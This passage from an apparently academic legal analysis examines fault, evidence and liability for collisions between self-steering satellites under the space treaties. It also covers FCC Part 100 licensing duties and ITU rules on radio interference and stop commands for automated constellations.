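Maritime law has long accepted a similar result. *Contractual and tortious maritime liability regimes and the introduction of autonomous vessels* (Carey, 2023) describes Lord Stowell's judgment in *The Woodrop-Sims* (1815), in which he held that each party bears its own loss when a storm or another overwhelming force causes a collision and neither ship is to blame. This part of the liability gap existed long before AI, and it can arise without AI when a valve breaks without warning. AI would widen the gap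 if it made blameless failures more common. Most manoeuvrable satellites now move on a fixed threshold, so the gap is probably much narrower than the literature on learning systems suggests. The excuse also weakens after the first accident, because other operators can then foresee the same failure and test for it.

Chatzipanagiotis proposes a minimum standard that would reduce the gap further. An AI system would be at fault if it caused damage that a reasonable person operating a conventional satellite would most likely have avoided. This would help a claimant whose satellite was hit because of a mistake that no competent engineer would have made. But it departs from his view that fault lies in human conduct, because a company could be liable even after doing everything reasonable to prevent the mistake. He recognises that the comparison makes no sense for tasks people cannot do, and that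 it sets too low a standard for tasks machines do better.

A different gap appears when the launching State is not responsible for the careless company. Suppose an operator in State A, the launching State, buys avoidance software from a company in State S, and State S took no part in the launch. The supplier hides a serious defect that the operator could not have found with reasonable tests. State A can argue that it is not responsible for the foreign supplier, and State S is not liable under the Convention because it is not a launching State. Li warns that the victim may be left without a remedy.

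Wedenig and Nelson (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Outer Space*, examine whether the software developer's State could instead be responsible under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty. That would depend partly on whether writing the software counts as a national activity in space. The argument seems easier to make about a contractor that runs the avoidance system every day than about one that sold a program years earlier. Even if the argument succeeds, the victim would have to claim outside the Liability Convention's procedure.

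Gal and colleagues suggest that a claimant who cannot prove fault could instead claim directly under Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty, which does not mention fault. The Liability Convention does not expressly rule this out, but one objection is that the Convention should prevail because it is the more specific treaty. The objection is strong when the States are parties to both treaties, since Article III of the Convention would have little purpose if a claimant could avoid it by citing Article VII. The direct route looks more promising if one of the States never joined the Convention.

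### Two satellites that dodge into each other

The earlier example of two satellites that dodge to the same height can be treated as a legal claim. State A's satellite, due to pass 100 metres below State B's, climbs 400 metres while B's climbs 300, and they collide. Both programs decided twelve hours beforehand, and neither operator published its planned manoeuvre. A's satellite was worth $40 million and B's $100 million. Private companies ran both satellites under licences from their own governments, which were also the only launching States.

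In *Autonomy Has Outpaced International Space Law*, Ormsbee (2025) illustrates this sort of problem with the 2021 encounter between a Starlink satellite and a OneWeb satellite, saying that both companies' automated systems detected the danger. The parallel is only partial, because people at OneWeb decided to move its satellite and SpaceX switched off automatic avoidance on the Starlink satellite.

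Both States owed each other due regard. Each could argue that no binding international rule required its operator to publish the planned manoeuvre. But many operators share such plans, doing so takes little effort, and the danger of two satellites dodging into each other is well known. Each operator also knew that the other satellite could manoeuvre, yet used a program built on the assumption that it would stay on course. A tribunal applying a standard of care would probably find both companies careless, unless one had a good reason for not sharing its plan, such as a sudden communications failure.

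Causation is harder to prove. If either satellite had stayed on course, they would have missed each other by at least 300 metres, so both manoeuvres were necessary for the collision. But the claimant has to show that the carelessness made a difference. If B's program checked other operators' plans, it could have cancelled its climb had A published one, so A's failure to publish was a cause of the collision. If B's program never read such plans, publishing A's would have changed nothing unless a person noticed it. A could use that as a defence, and B would then do better to attack A's decision to let its program assume that B's satellite would not move. The same reasoning applies to A's claim against B, with the roles reversed.

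The Convention has no specific rule for reducing compensation when both States were at fault. But its rule on compensation refers to international law, and the International Law Commission's articles on State responsibility take account of negligence by the victim. If a tribunal found A and B equally at fault and halved both claims, A would owe B $50 million and B would owe A $20 million. A would therefore pay B a net $30 million, and each would bear $70 million of the total loss.

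In a variant of this case, A's operator sends its planned path directly to B's operator ten hours before the encounter. An engineer there reads the message and understands the danger but does nothing, even though there is plenty of time to cancel B's climb. If B's satellite had stayed on course, A's would have passed 300 metres above it.

B's fault is now much easier to prove, because a person knew about the danger, could have prevented the collision and did nothing. A doesn't need to see B's software to prove that it sent the message. B might still argue that A should have waited for a reply before moving. If the tribunal put 90% of the fault on B and 10% on A, B would owe A $36 million and A would owe B $10 million. B would therefore pay a net $26 million, whereas in the original case it received $30 million.

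The choice between the meanings of fault also matters less after the message:

| Meaning of fault | Neither operator shares its plan | B's operator ignores A's message |
|---|---|---|
| Blameworthy state of mind | Probably no fault unless someone knew of the danger | B is at fault |
| Departure from a standard of care | Both are probably at fault | B is mainly at fault |
| Breach of international law | Both are at fault if their conduct breached due regard | B is probably in breach of due regard |

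If a software bug had kept the engineer from seeing the message, as happened with SpaceX's paging system in 2019, B would probably not have had a blameworthy state of mind. B might still be at fault under a standard of care if it had failed to test the paging system or provide a backup.

A year later, a fragment from the collision destroys a satellite belonging to State C, which has to prove that A or B was at fault. In the original case, C could argue that two satellites with known positions and working thrusters do not normally collide unless somebody has been careless. That inference is reasonable, but A and B could each rebut it by showing that they took proper precautions. In the other case, the ignored message would give C much stronger evidence against B.

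C also has to prove where the fragment came from. Völkerrechtsblog's *The Limits of Liability* (2026) reports that surveillance systems actively track fewer than 37,000 objects, while more than 1.1 million pieces of debris are at least a centimetre across. If an untracked fragment hit C's satellite, C might never be able to connect it to the collision. Hertzfeld (2010) argued that fault liability for accidents in space would rarely, if ever, compensate injured parties, and C's position shows why. C may benefit if A and B claim against each other, because each would then have a reason to produce evidence of the other's fault, but it may never see that evidence if they settle privately.

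### Who holds the evidence

Outsiders can often establish how two satellites moved, but the records that explain why are usually in the hands of the company whose conduct is in question:

| Record | Who usually has it | What it could prove |
|---|---|---|
| Commands and satellite telemetry | The operator, if the satellite transmitted them before impact | What the program ordered and whether the thrusters worked |
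| Software version and settings | The operator or software supplier | Which threshold and assumptions the program used |
| Training data and test reports | The developer | Whether careful testing would have exposed the failure |
| Warnings, messages and shared ephemerides | The sender, recipient and screening service | What each operator knew and when |
| Radar and telescope data | Military networks and private tracking firms | Where the satellites went |
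| Licence files | The regulator, which may publish some of them | What the State knew about the system |

Redigonda suggests using tracking data to check whether operators followed agreed rules. That would work well for a rule about publishing manoeuvres, because an investigator could compare the published path with the real one. Tracking data would be less useful for enforcing a rule about testing, because it doesn't show how many simulations a company ran.

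Li argues that claimants have better access to information now than when States negotiated the Convention, citing websites that catalogue spacecraft and companies that publish findings about accidents. These sources may help identify a satellite or explain a launch failure, but they rarely include the settings and test records that would prove fault after a bad manoeuvre.

State B cannot order State A to produce those records, because states are legally equal and B has no authority over A's files or companies unless A has agreed to disclosure. A claims commission cannot compel disclosure either. A may withhold the records to protect trade secrets or military information, and export controls may restrict what a company can give to a foreign government. A national court could order disclosure in a lawsuit against the company, but B could not pursue its claim under the Convention while that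 lawsuit was pending.

A tribunal can still draw conclusions from indirect evidence. In the *Corfu Channel* case in 1949, the International Court of Justice considered whether Albania knew about mines in its waters that had damaged British warships. Because Albania alone controlled the territory, the court gave Britain more freedom to rely on inference and circumstantial evidence. By analogy, a claims commission could make similar allowances for a claimant State if the other State alone controlled the software logs. But Britain also refused to produce naval orders that the court had requested, citing secrecy, and the court drew no conclusion against it. A State that withholds its logs will therefore not automatically lose.

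The Convention also sets no standard of proof, so it is unclear how certain a tribunal would have to be. *The Limits of Liability* favours the balance of probabilities, under which a claim succeeds if it is more likely than not to be true. It cites individual judges of the International Court of Justice who supported a lower standard for less serious allegations. That standard seems suitable for compensation after a satellite collision, because the dispute is about money rather than an alleged international crime. It would help a claimant with incomplete logs, but not one with no evidence connecting the damage to anyone's fault.

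Even when both sides produce data, they may disagree about how to interpret it. *The Limits of Liability* notes that there is no institutional mechanism for appointing neutral technical experts. A claims commission might have to choose between two simulations, each run by one operator's engineers using their own assumptions about the other satellite.

Evidence may also disappear before a tribunal asks for it. International aviation standards require large airliners to carry crash-protected flight recorders. The space treaties do not require spacecraft to carry an equivalent, or operators to keep old software versions. A company that routinely overwrites its settings could therefore destroy the best evidence without breaking any treaty rule on record-keeping.

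## What an FCC licence demands of a self-steering satellite

The space treaties contain no rule on when a satellite must move to avoid a collision or which records its operator must keep, but a national regulator can set such rules as licence conditions. SpaceX runs most active satellites and is licensed by the FCC, the US communications regulator, so FCC licences matter most for automated collision avoidance.

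### Why a radio regulator polices collisions

Every working satellite has to receive commands and send back data, and under the Communications Act of 1934 no private American operator may transmit without the FCC's permission. The Federal Aviation Administration licenses launches and re-entries, and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration licenses private satellites that observe the Earth, but Congress has never given any agency general power over how private satellites move. The FCC filled that gap by considering debris when it decides whether a licence would serve the public interest, which is the Act's basic test.

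That reasoning can be challenged because the Act governs communications and does not mention debris. In September 2022, leaders of the House science committee from both parties asked the FCC to delay a rule on satellite disposal, arguing that Congress had not clearly given it the authority. The FCC's position became harder to defend in 2024, when the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* that courts must interpret statutes themselves rather than defer to an agency's reasonable reading.

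The FCC's *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026), the order that sets out its newest rules, links safety to the agency's core job by arguing that good ephemerides both reduce collision risk and support the efficient use of radio spectrum. This argument is persuasive for a constellation that carries internet traffic, since a wrecked satellite cannot transmit, but less so for a spacecraft that uses radio mainly to receive commands, such as one that repairs other satellites.

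The FCC may also leave some of its review to other agencies. The Commerce Department's Office of Space Commerce has proposed a voluntary certificate for space missions, and the FCC plans to incorporate such certificates into its licences where it can. It is also working with other agencies to let applicants leave out material that another agency reviews, possibly including their debris plans. The FCC would still check compliance with its own rules and punish breaches.

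### From a promise to a duty

When the FCC's debris rules began in 2004, they mainly required applicants to disclose how they would limit debris. In 2020 the FCC added numerical measures of risk and required applicants to certify how they would respond to a conjunction warning. In 2022 it gave operators five years to remove a satellite from low orbit after its mission, down from an earlier guideline of 25. A 2024 order clarified what applicants had to disclose about their satellites' ability to manoeuvre. These requirements are in Part 25 of the FCC's rules.

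On 22 July 2026 the FCC adopted Part 100, which will replace Part 25. The FCC wants a "licensing assembly line" in which it presumes that an application serves the public interest if it meets published criteria. Applicants state whether they will meet each criterion and file a debris plan to support their answers, but the FCC does not have to review or approve the plan before granting the licence. It relies on declarations made under penalty of perjury, a public comment period that normally lasts 15 days, and penalties afterwards. It rejected a proposal to check licensees' compliance periodically.

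The FCC has adopted Part 100, but sections 100.1 to 100.304, which include all the space safety rules, will not take effect until the White House's Office of Management and Budget has reviewed the information the FCC wants to collect and the FCC's Space Bureau has announced a date. Part 25 applies until then. After that date, existing licensees must also follow the new operating rules, subject to the terms of their licences.

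| Subject | Part 25, until its replacement | Part 100, once in force |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction warnings | Applicants certify how they will respond | Every operator has a direct duty to respond |
| Tracking | Applicants explain how others can track the satellite | Newly licensed satellites must be trackable |
| Ephemerides | Applicants disclose what they plan to share | Operators must share them, including planned manoeuvres |
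| Contact for collision avoidance | No general duty | Operators must name someone available at all hours |
| Safety reports | Some licences require them | Every non-geostationary satellite system must report twice a year |
| Disposal from low orbit | Within five years of the end of the mission | Within five years of the end of the mission |

Most of these duties also apply to foreign operators that have the FCC's permission to serve the American market. The FCC cannot regulate a foreign constellation that never seeks American customers, even if its satellites cross Starlink's path on every orbit.

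### What operators will have to share

Avoidance software cannot avoid an object that no sensor tracks, so Section 100.261(a) requires satellites to be trackable. The FCC presumes that a satellite in low orbit meets this test if its smallest dimension is at least 10 centimetres. Applicants for smaller satellites must explain how they will track them. The FCC has proposed a one-metre threshold for this presumption in higher orbits, where small objects are harder to see.

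Section 100.201(c) requires operators to submit "accurate and timely" ephemerides for all their spacecraft, along with the predicted path and its uncertainty for any planned manoeuvre. Operators must send the data to the US Space Force's tracking squadron and to at least one FCC-approved American tracking service. The rule has no exception for manoeuvres chosen by software. If it had bound both operators in the earlier case of two satellites that dodged to the same height, both would probably have breached it by not publishing their plans.

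The value of sharing manoeuvre plans depends on how soon operators must upload a new one. For now the FCC only encourages an update every eight hours below 2,000 kilometres and every 24 hours above that, and it has left the Space Bureau to set the schedule, the format and the approved services. If a self-steering satellite's software chooses a manoeuvre 12 hours before a close approach and the operator uploads it eight hours later, other operators have four hours left to react.

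NASA and SpaceX both asked for at least three updates a day for low satellites, NASA up to 500 kilometres and SpaceX up to 750. Manifest Space wanted an update every second below 4,000 kilometres, but no other commenter supported this. For automated fleets, it would make more sense to count the time allowed for an update from when the software chooses a manoeuvre, and the word "timely" lets the Space Bureau do that.

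The FCC also encourages operators to share their ephemerides with other operators and to report when a satellite cannot manoeuvre or its collision avoidance is out of service. Such a notice could prevent an accident if another operator is relying on the satellite to give way as it usually does. The notice remains voluntary unless the Space Bureau adds it to the required data.

Operators must name a contact for collision avoidance who is available around the clock and "authorized and capable of making operational decisions". NASA, SpaceX and Blue Origin were among those who asked for this. ESA's engineers could have telephoned such a contact when SpaceX's paging system failed during the Aeolus encounter in 2019.

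The twice-yearly safety reports must state how many conjunctions were identified, how many led to a manoeuvre or to coordination with another operator, and how many satellites left service or re-entered the atmosphere. They need not state the threshold at which the satellites manoeuvre, so the counts are a poor measure of danger.

The reports also do not have to describe failed avoidance manoeuvres. When the FCC approved the first 7,500 second-generation Starlink satellites in 2022, it required SpaceX to report any difficulties with collision avoidance, which is probably why SpaceX's latest report lists 22 failures. Part 100 does not require this of other operators. NASA wanted the reports to cover high-risk events and the quality of ephemerides, but the FCC declined for now because of the burden on companies. It has asked for comments on adding high-risk events and satellites that fail to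 manoeuvre as intended.

### "All possible steps"

Section 100.261(b) comes closest to requiring evasive manoeuvres. An operator that receives a conjunction warning must review it and take "all possible steps" to assess the risk and reduce it. For example, it should contact the operator of any active spacecraft involved, share ephemerides and other operational information, and change the satellite's orientation or operations.

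No operator could follow this rule literally. Conjunction messages arrive constantly, and a satellite with propellant can nearly always move a little farther away. An operator that moved its satellites every time would keep steering them into new conjunctions and would soon run out of propellant. The rule also doesn't specify the probability or distance at which a routine message becomes a warning.

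Section 100.261(b) is worded more strictly than the Part 25 text it replaces. Under Part 25, applicants certified that they would take all possible steps to assess the risk and would mitigate it "if necessary". The new section omits "if necessary", although the FCC describes the change as merely removing a certification and refers to "the necessary actions" to reduce the risk. Under Section 100.111, applicants still certify only that they will take "appropriate steps". A court would probably read these passages together and expect what a careful operator would have considered necessary, which is close to the standard-of-care reading of fault under the Liability Convention.

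On this reading, an operator may have its fleet manoeuvre whenever the probability of collision crosses a fixed threshold. Comparing the two numbers is one way to assess the risk, and the operator, which bears the duty, can use software to carry out its review. It would also be hard to accuse SpaceX of moving its satellites too rarely, because its threshold is far more cautious than the usual benchmark.

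But staying below a threshold would not always be enough. Very poor data can push the calculated probability below even SpaceX's threshold, as an earlier example showed. Requesting better tracking and asking the other company for its ephemeris would still be possible steps to assess the risk.

A fixed threshold also looks inadequate if the other spacecraft has a crew. Suppose the software moves the satellite only when the chance of a collision reaches 1 in 10,000, and it calculates a 1 in 20,000 chance of hitting a space station. The operator could hardly claim to have taken all possible steps if it neither called the station's controllers nor considered a small manoeuvre.

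For two self-steering satellites, contacting the other operator may be the most useful step on the FCC's list. A program that only calculates a collision probability and fires the thrusters skips that step. An automatic exchange in which one satellite accepts the duty to move, like the one NASA and SpaceX tested with the Starling satellites, would serve the rule's purpose better than an unread email.

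### Software that nobody has to test or disclose

Part 100's rules on debris, conjunction warnings and safety reports do not require a person to approve a manoeuvre. They also do not require an operator to test its avoidance software, explain how the software decides or state the threshold at which it acts.

An applicant for a non-geostationary system must describe the "design, operation, capability and reliability" of any manoeuvring system. If the satellite steers itself, an honest account of reliability would have to cover the software that fires the thrusters. But a company could describe its thrusters and propellant, say little about the software, and still receive a licence before anyone at the FCC had examined the plan.

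A regulator can learn even less about the software from the collision estimate in the application. The FCC asks applicants to certify that each satellite has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting an object of 10 centimetres or more during its time in orbit. They may count the risk as zero for any period in which the satellite "will be maneuvered effectively". This lets applicants assume that avoidance works, so the estimate leaves out how often it fails, which is what a regulator of self-steering satellites would most want to know.

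Section 100.260 requires an operator to follow whatever it put in its debris plan and to notify the FCC of significant changes within 30 days after they take effect. If the plan gives a threshold of 1 in a million, a later switch to 1 in 10,000 would probably be significant. A company that never mentioned a threshold would have nothing to update, so the rule gives applicants a reason to be vague. Even a company that reports on time may have run thousands of satellites on a new setting for a month before the FCC learns of it.

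Applicants must certify that they can command their satellites to stop transmitting immediately, but they do not have to certify that anyone can stop a manoeuvre. The requirement for a contact "capable of making operational decisions" is a weak basis for a general duty of human override, because the FCC adopted it so that operators could reach each other in an emergency. One could still argue that a contact who cannot override the software does not meet the requirement.

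The FCC's request for further comments, issued with the new rules, does not fill this gap. On collision avoidance, the FCC asks whether operators should share ephemerides more often than every eight hours, and whether spacecraft that approach or service others need a tighter schedule. It also asks whether satellites should remain able to avoid collisions until they re-enter. NASA had suggested that satellites in large constellations retain this ability until they descend to a very low altitude, such as 250 kilometres. None of these questions concerns how an operator should test its software or when a person should be able to intervene.

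Shortage of time is a good reason not to require human approval, but it does not justify having no duty to test or disclose. An operator can test and disclose before launch without delaying any manoeuvre, and a claimant would need the resulting records to prove fault after a collision.

### Conditions for Starlink and Starmind

The FCC can set extra requirements for a particular company through its licence. Its *Authorization and Order* (2026), issued by the Space Bureau on 9 January, approved another 7,500 second-generation Starlink satellites, bringing the total to 15,000. SpaceX may fly them in orbits between 340 and 485 kilometres, and is to lower satellites already at 525 to 535 kilometres. SatNews (2026) reported that the FCC deferred its decision on the remaining 14,988, which were meant for orbits above 600 kilometres. Keeping the fleet low limits the harm from faulty software or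 thrusters, because air drag removes dead satellites and debris sooner.

The January licence also binds SpaceX to the specifications and commitments in its own applications, unless the FCC has specified otherwise. If SpaceX promised in an application to avoid other spacecraft in a certain way, it has to do so even though no general rule requires it.

The 2022 approval required SpaceX to stop launching second-generation satellites if those that failed in orbit accumulated 100 "object-years", the total time the dead satellites would take to fall from orbit. Ten dead satellites that each took ten years to fall would reach the limit. Such a limit gives a company a strong reason to build reliable satellites without requiring the FCC to understand their design. A similar limit on failed avoidance manoeuvres could do the same for software, if companies reported their failures honestly.

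On 25 November 2026 the FCC approved Starmind, a much larger SpaceX constellation of orbiting data centres. It allowed up to one million satellites but deferred part of the application, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan for Up to 1 Million Orbital Compute* (2026). Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, gives their altitudes as 500 to 1,002 kilometres. SpaceX had applied for orbits up to 2,000 kilometres, so the deferred part probably includes the higher ones. Aviation Week's *FCC Greenlights SpaceX Plan For Orbital Data Centers* reports that the first satellites are to deploy by 2033, which leaves the FCC several years to tighten its general rules.

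At this scale, the assumption that avoidance works matters a great deal. If each of a million satellites had a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting a large object during its lifetime, there would be 1,000 such collisions on average. If the applicant counts avoidance as fully effective, the estimate is zero. The actual number would depend largely on how reliable the avoidance software is, and the FCC does not require anyone to test it.

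The satellites' size would make collisions harder to avoid. Szondy puts them at 70 to 75 metres, so two of them would have a combined radius of about 70 metres, compared with 29 metres for two of Starlink's V2 minis. For the same miss distance and the same fairly large uncertainty in position, the probability of collision would be nearly six times as high. According to an FCC notice on the application, SpaceX plans different versions of the hardware for different orbits, so testing one version may be of little help in assessing another.

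The Secure World Foundation, a nonprofit that works on the sustainable use of space, and the American Astronomical Society both raised concerns. *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026) lists collisions, the effects of re-entering satellites on the atmosphere, and harm to optical and radio astronomy. On 6 March, the foundation had filed its *Comments on SpaceX’s Orbital Data Center Application* (2026) in the FCC's consultation. In the separate Part 100 proceedings, it had asked the FCC to set the schedule for sharing ephemerides according to what a spacecraft does, with more frequent updates from servicing craft that often manoeuvre.

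NASA also commented on Starmind, raising disposal, debris, collision risk and launch coordination. In its reply to objectors, SpaceX (2026) said it was addressing these points directly with NASA under their existing agreements. It promised to work with NASA to protect crewed spacecraft, science missions and launch opportunities. Such cooperation is valuable, but European and Chinese operators are not parties to those agreements and cannot enforce them.

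Four months before it approved Starmind, the FCC declined to write special avoidance rules for large constellations, partly because neither it nor NASA had settled how many satellites made a constellation "large". Starmind, a million-satellite constellation, would count as large under any sensible definition.

### Fines

The FCC has penalised companies for conduct related to debris, but the penalties have been small. In January 2018 the start-up Swarm Technologies launched four tiny satellites on an Indian rocket, a month after the FCC had rejected its application because sensors might not track them reliably. Swarm agreed in December 2018 to pay $900,000 and to notify the FCC before future launches. The satellites were less than three centimetres thick, so they would not qualify for Part 100's presumption that a satellite is trackable.

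In 2012, the broadcaster DISH committed to retiring its satellite EchoStar-7 about 300 kilometres above geostationary orbit. The satellite ran short of propellant, and DISH left it only about 122 kilometres above. In October 2023, DISH admitted liability and paid $150,000, the FCC's first penalty over space debris. The penalty was less than 0.001% of DISH's 2022 revenue of about $16.7 billion.

Neither case involved a collision, and both breaches were easy to prove. Swarm had launched without permission, and anyone with tracking data could measure EchoStar-7's altitude. It would be much harder to prove that a company had failed to take "all possible steps" when its software compared a probability with a threshold and stayed on course.

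A company may worry more about future licences than about fines. Under Part 100, an applicant with a history of breaking the rules loses the presumption that its new application serves the public interest. This could harm an operator that regularly needs approval for more satellites. The FCC can also revoke a licence, but the satellites would still be in orbit. An operator whose licence ends under Part 100's termination rules must therefore keep control of them until they come down.

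None of this compensates a victim, since fines go to the US Treasury. Part 100 also requires some constellation operators to post a $10 million bond, but that is also payable to the Treasury and is meant to deter companies from reserving spectrum and then failing to launch. A later section covers the FCC's proposal that licensees indemnify the US government against claims.

### A licence breach as evidence of fault

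A foreign government could use a licence breach to support a claim under the Liability Convention. Suppose an American satellite swerves into a Japanese one, and the American operator had not uploaded the planned manoeuvre as Section 100.201(c) required. Japan could argue that the United States itself considered this precaution necessary, and that the operator knew about it and could easily have taken it. Japan would have stronger evidence if the operator had already admitted the breach in a settlement with the FCC, as DISH did.

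A claims commission could treat an FCC rule as evidence of what careful operators do, especially if other countries had similar rules or most operators followed the practice anyway. Breaking the rule would not by itself prove fault, because American regulations do not define fault in an international treaty. In the *ELSI* case of 1989, the International Court of Justice held that an act can be unlawful in national law without violating a treaty, and vice versa.

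Japan would still have to connect the breach to the collision. The connection is strong if the Japanese operator would have stayed clear had it seen the missing plan. A breach such as filing a safety report a month late would probably have nothing to do with the accident. The FCC's public files could help in either case because they may contain the American company's debris plan and its promises about avoiding collisions, although companies can ask the FCC to keep some material confidential.

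An operator could follow every FCC rule and still be at fault. For example, Part 100 does not forbid it from deploying avoidance software that it has not tested against other self-steering satellites. Japan could then also accuse the United States of poor supervision, noting that the FCC can grant licences without reviewing debris plans and has rejected periodic checks. The United States could answer that it supervises through reports, shared ephemerides and the threat of penalties. That answer would be more convincing if the fault were a late upload than if it were defective software, which the FCC had never asked about.

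## Radio interference caused by automated systems

A satellite can harm another operator without coming near that operator's spacecraft. If it transmits on the wrong frequency, in the wrong direction or with too much power, it can drown out a signal meant for someone else. In large constellations, software continually chooses the frequency, direction and power, and no person could approve each choice.

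### How software chooses a beam

A satellite 480 kilometres up stays above the horizon of any one place for about 11 minutes at most, so a constellation has to keep handing customers from one satellite to the next. The FCC's *Modernizing Spectrum Sharing for Satellite Broadband* (2026), an order adopted on 30 April, explains that operators assign capacity through complex global resource-management systems. Each customer must be assigned a satellite, a frequency, a beam direction and a power level. Modern satellites can redirect their narrow beams electronically, so software can change these assignments very quickly.

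A 60-centimetre television dish on the equator, pointed straight up at a geostationary satellite, is most sensitive within a cone about three degrees wide. A satellite at 480 kilometres crosses that cone in three to four seconds and is about 75 times closer to the dish than the geostationary one. If both satellites sent the same power towards the dish on the same frequency, the low satellite's signal would arrive about 5,600 times as strong, and the picture would break up.

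Whether interference occurs depends on which satellite the software picks. Another satellite in the same constellation might serve the same customers from 10 degrees away, where the dish is roughly a thousand times less sensitive. According to the FCC, operators protect geostationary networks mainly by limiting how many beams may serve one place on the same frequency, reducing power, and setting an avoidance angle, which keeps a satellite from transmitting when it is too close to the line between a dish and a geostationary satellite.

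Small changes to these settings can have large effects. One simulation submitted to the FCC modelled Amazon's constellation with 16 beams on the same frequency. A ground station in New Mexico lost its link for an extra 0.01% of the time (less than an hour a year) with an avoidance angle of six degrees, and an extra 1.37% (about five days a year) with an angle of two degrees.

Suppose an operator in State A forgets to add State B's new geostationary satellite to the list its software protects, so dishes in State B repeatedly lose their signal for a few seconds. That could count as harmful interference, which includes repeated interruption of a service that follows the ITU's rules. A learning system could cause the same interruptions even with a complete list if its training rewarded fast internet service and nobody had made the avoidance angle a fixed limit.

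### Filing, coordination and recording

Article 45 of the ITU's Constitution requires all radio stations to operate without causing harmful interference to other member states' radio services that comply with the Radio Regulations. A state cannot answer a complaint by saying that software chose the beam, because the rule concerns the effect of the transmission. Military stations have more freedom under Article 48, but must still avoid harmful interference as far as possible.

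States try to prevent conflicts by filing their plans in advance, under Articles 9 and 11 of the ITU's *Radio Regulations* (2020). State A's administration sends the ITU's Radiocommunication Bureau a description of the planned network, and the Bureau publishes it. Where Article 9 requires coordination, administrations that expect interference normally have four months to object. The two sides then negotiate, perhaps over power levels or the areas each network will serve. Under Article 11, State A later notifies the Bureau of the frequencies it will use, and the Bureau checks them and records them in the Master International Frequency Register.

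A filing sets out orbits, frequencies and maximum powers, but does not list individual transmissions. Software can therefore make millions of choices within those limits without a new filing. If the software exceeds them, the state that made the filing is using its frequencies in a way that other administrations had no chance to examine.

A network can be entered in the Register despite an objection. If the Bureau returns a notice because coordination is incomplete, No. 11.41 allows State A to resubmit it and insist on reconsideration, provided State A says that it tried to reach agreement and failed. The Bureau then records the frequencies and notes whose networks led to the unfavourable finding. But under No. 11.42, if State A's network causes harmful interference to one of those networks, State A must eliminate the interference immediately after receiving a report with the details.

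To comply with No. 11.42, the operator of an automated constellation needs a quick way to impose a new limit on its software, such as barring one frequency over one country. An operator that first had to retrain or rewrite its scheduling software could hardly act immediately. The condition also creates a risk for investors, because a recorded frequency may turn out to be unusable where the objecting State's network operates.

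The ITU's Radiocommunication Bureau had a backlog of satellite filings, and the ITU was strengthening the Bureau's space department for two years to clear it (ITU, 2026). At its meeting in June and July 2026, the ITU's Radio Regulations Board, an elected panel that oversees the application of the rules, encouraged the Bureau to keep trying to process filings on time.

### Power limits for low satellites

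Under No. 22.2 of the Radio Regulations, reproduced in the ITU's *Space services*, non-geostationary systems, including those in low orbit, must not cause "unacceptable interference" to geostationary networks that provide fixed communications or broadcasting. They also generally cannot claim protection from those networks.

In several widely used frequency bands, Article 22 turns this duty into numerical limits on equivalent power flux-density (EPFD). This is the combined strength of a constellation's signals at a dish, adjusted for how sensitive the dish is in each satellite's direction:

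EPFD = 10 log₁₀ Σᵢ [10^(Pᵢ/10) · Gₜ(θᵢ)/(4πdᵢ²) · Gᵣ(φᵢ)/Gᵣ,max]

The sum includes every satellite in the constellation that is visible from the dish. Pᵢ is the power that satellite *i* feeds to its antenna, Gₜ is how strongly that antenna concentrates power towards the dish, and dᵢ is the distance between the satellite and the dish. The last fraction is the dish's sensitivity in the satellite's direction relative to its sensitivity straight ahead. Scheduling software can't change the dish, but it can raise Pᵢ by transmitting more strongly, change Gₜ by redirecting the beam, and change dᵢ and the last fraction by using a different satellite.

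The limits allow brief peaks. For a 60-centimetre dish at 10.7 to 11.7 gigahertz, the signal may exceed −170.8 decibels for 1% of the time, about 14 minutes a day on average. It may exceed −165.3 decibels for 0.27% of the time, about four minutes a day, but may never exceed −160. These figures are relative to one watt per square metre in a 40-kilohertz band, and each 10-decibel increase is a tenfold increase in power.

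A constellation that meets the limits normally satisfies No. 22.2. If it exceeds the separate "operational" limits at a working ground station, its administration is in breach unless the administrations concerned have agreed otherwise. State B then does not have to show that the software made a bad choice or that anyone was careless.

The ITU's compliance software also does not have to predict what an operator's program will do, because it assumes that the constellation will always use the satellite with the worst geometry, often the one closest to the geostationary ring. This is a sensible precaution when a regulator cannot inspect the scheduling software, although the FCC criticises it as unrealistic and wasteful. The FCC takes the opposite approach to collisions, where it allows applicants to assume that avoidance works.

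Several constellations could each meet their own limits and still cause too much interference together. Article 22 therefore requires administrations to keep the combined signal below aggregate limits. Deciding which constellation should reduce its transmissions is difficult because each operator's software controls only its own satellites. The FCC notes that, more than 25 years after adopting the aggregate limits, States have not settled how to apply them.

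### What No. 22.1 demands

No. 22.1 of the Radio Regulations requires every kind of satellite to carry devices that ensure "immediate cessation of their radio emissions by telecommand" whenever the Regulations require it. A telecommand is a radio instruction sent to the satellite, usually from the ground.

The rule lets a satellite choose its own transmissions, but somebody must be able to overrule it. A program that weighs a stop command against other considerations would not comply, because it could keep transmitting. A satellite that switched its transmitter back on by itself after restarting its computer would not comply either. A timer that silences the satellite after a month is useful if the operator loses contact, but it cannot replace a command that works immediately.

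The stop command should also work when the satellite's main software has failed. The International Amateur Radio Union (IARU, 2019) says good engineering practice requires the shut-off system to function independently of all others. This advice is for amateur satellites, and the Regulations do not expressly require it, but the reasoning is even stronger for a satellite that controls its own beams. If the same computer handles both the beams and the stop command, one fault could start the interference and prevent anyone from ending it.

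Since No. 22.1 is about equipment on board, "immediate" probably means that the satellite must stop transmitting as soon as it receives the command. But a single ground station can reach a satellite at 480 kilometres for at most about 11 minutes of each 94-minute orbit, and on many orbits the satellite does not pass over it at all. An operator that needs hours to deliver the command may still break No. 11.42, if that rule requires it to eliminate the interference immediately. More ground stations, or links between satellites, would solve this problem.

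In a constellation, stopping one satellite's transmissions may do little to end interference. The satellite crosses the line between a ground station and a geostationary satellite in seconds, and the software may then assign the same frequency to the next satellite. An effective command has to stop the whole network from using that frequency in that area. No. 22.1 of the ITU Radio Regulations does not expressly require this, because its wording covers the equipment on each space station.

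Operators also need a way to turn off the customer beams without turning off the satellite's telemetry. If all transmissions stop, engineers lose the data they use to see where a self-steering satellite is going, and its collision-avoidance software might keep moving it. No. 22.1 does not require a command that stops manoeuvres.

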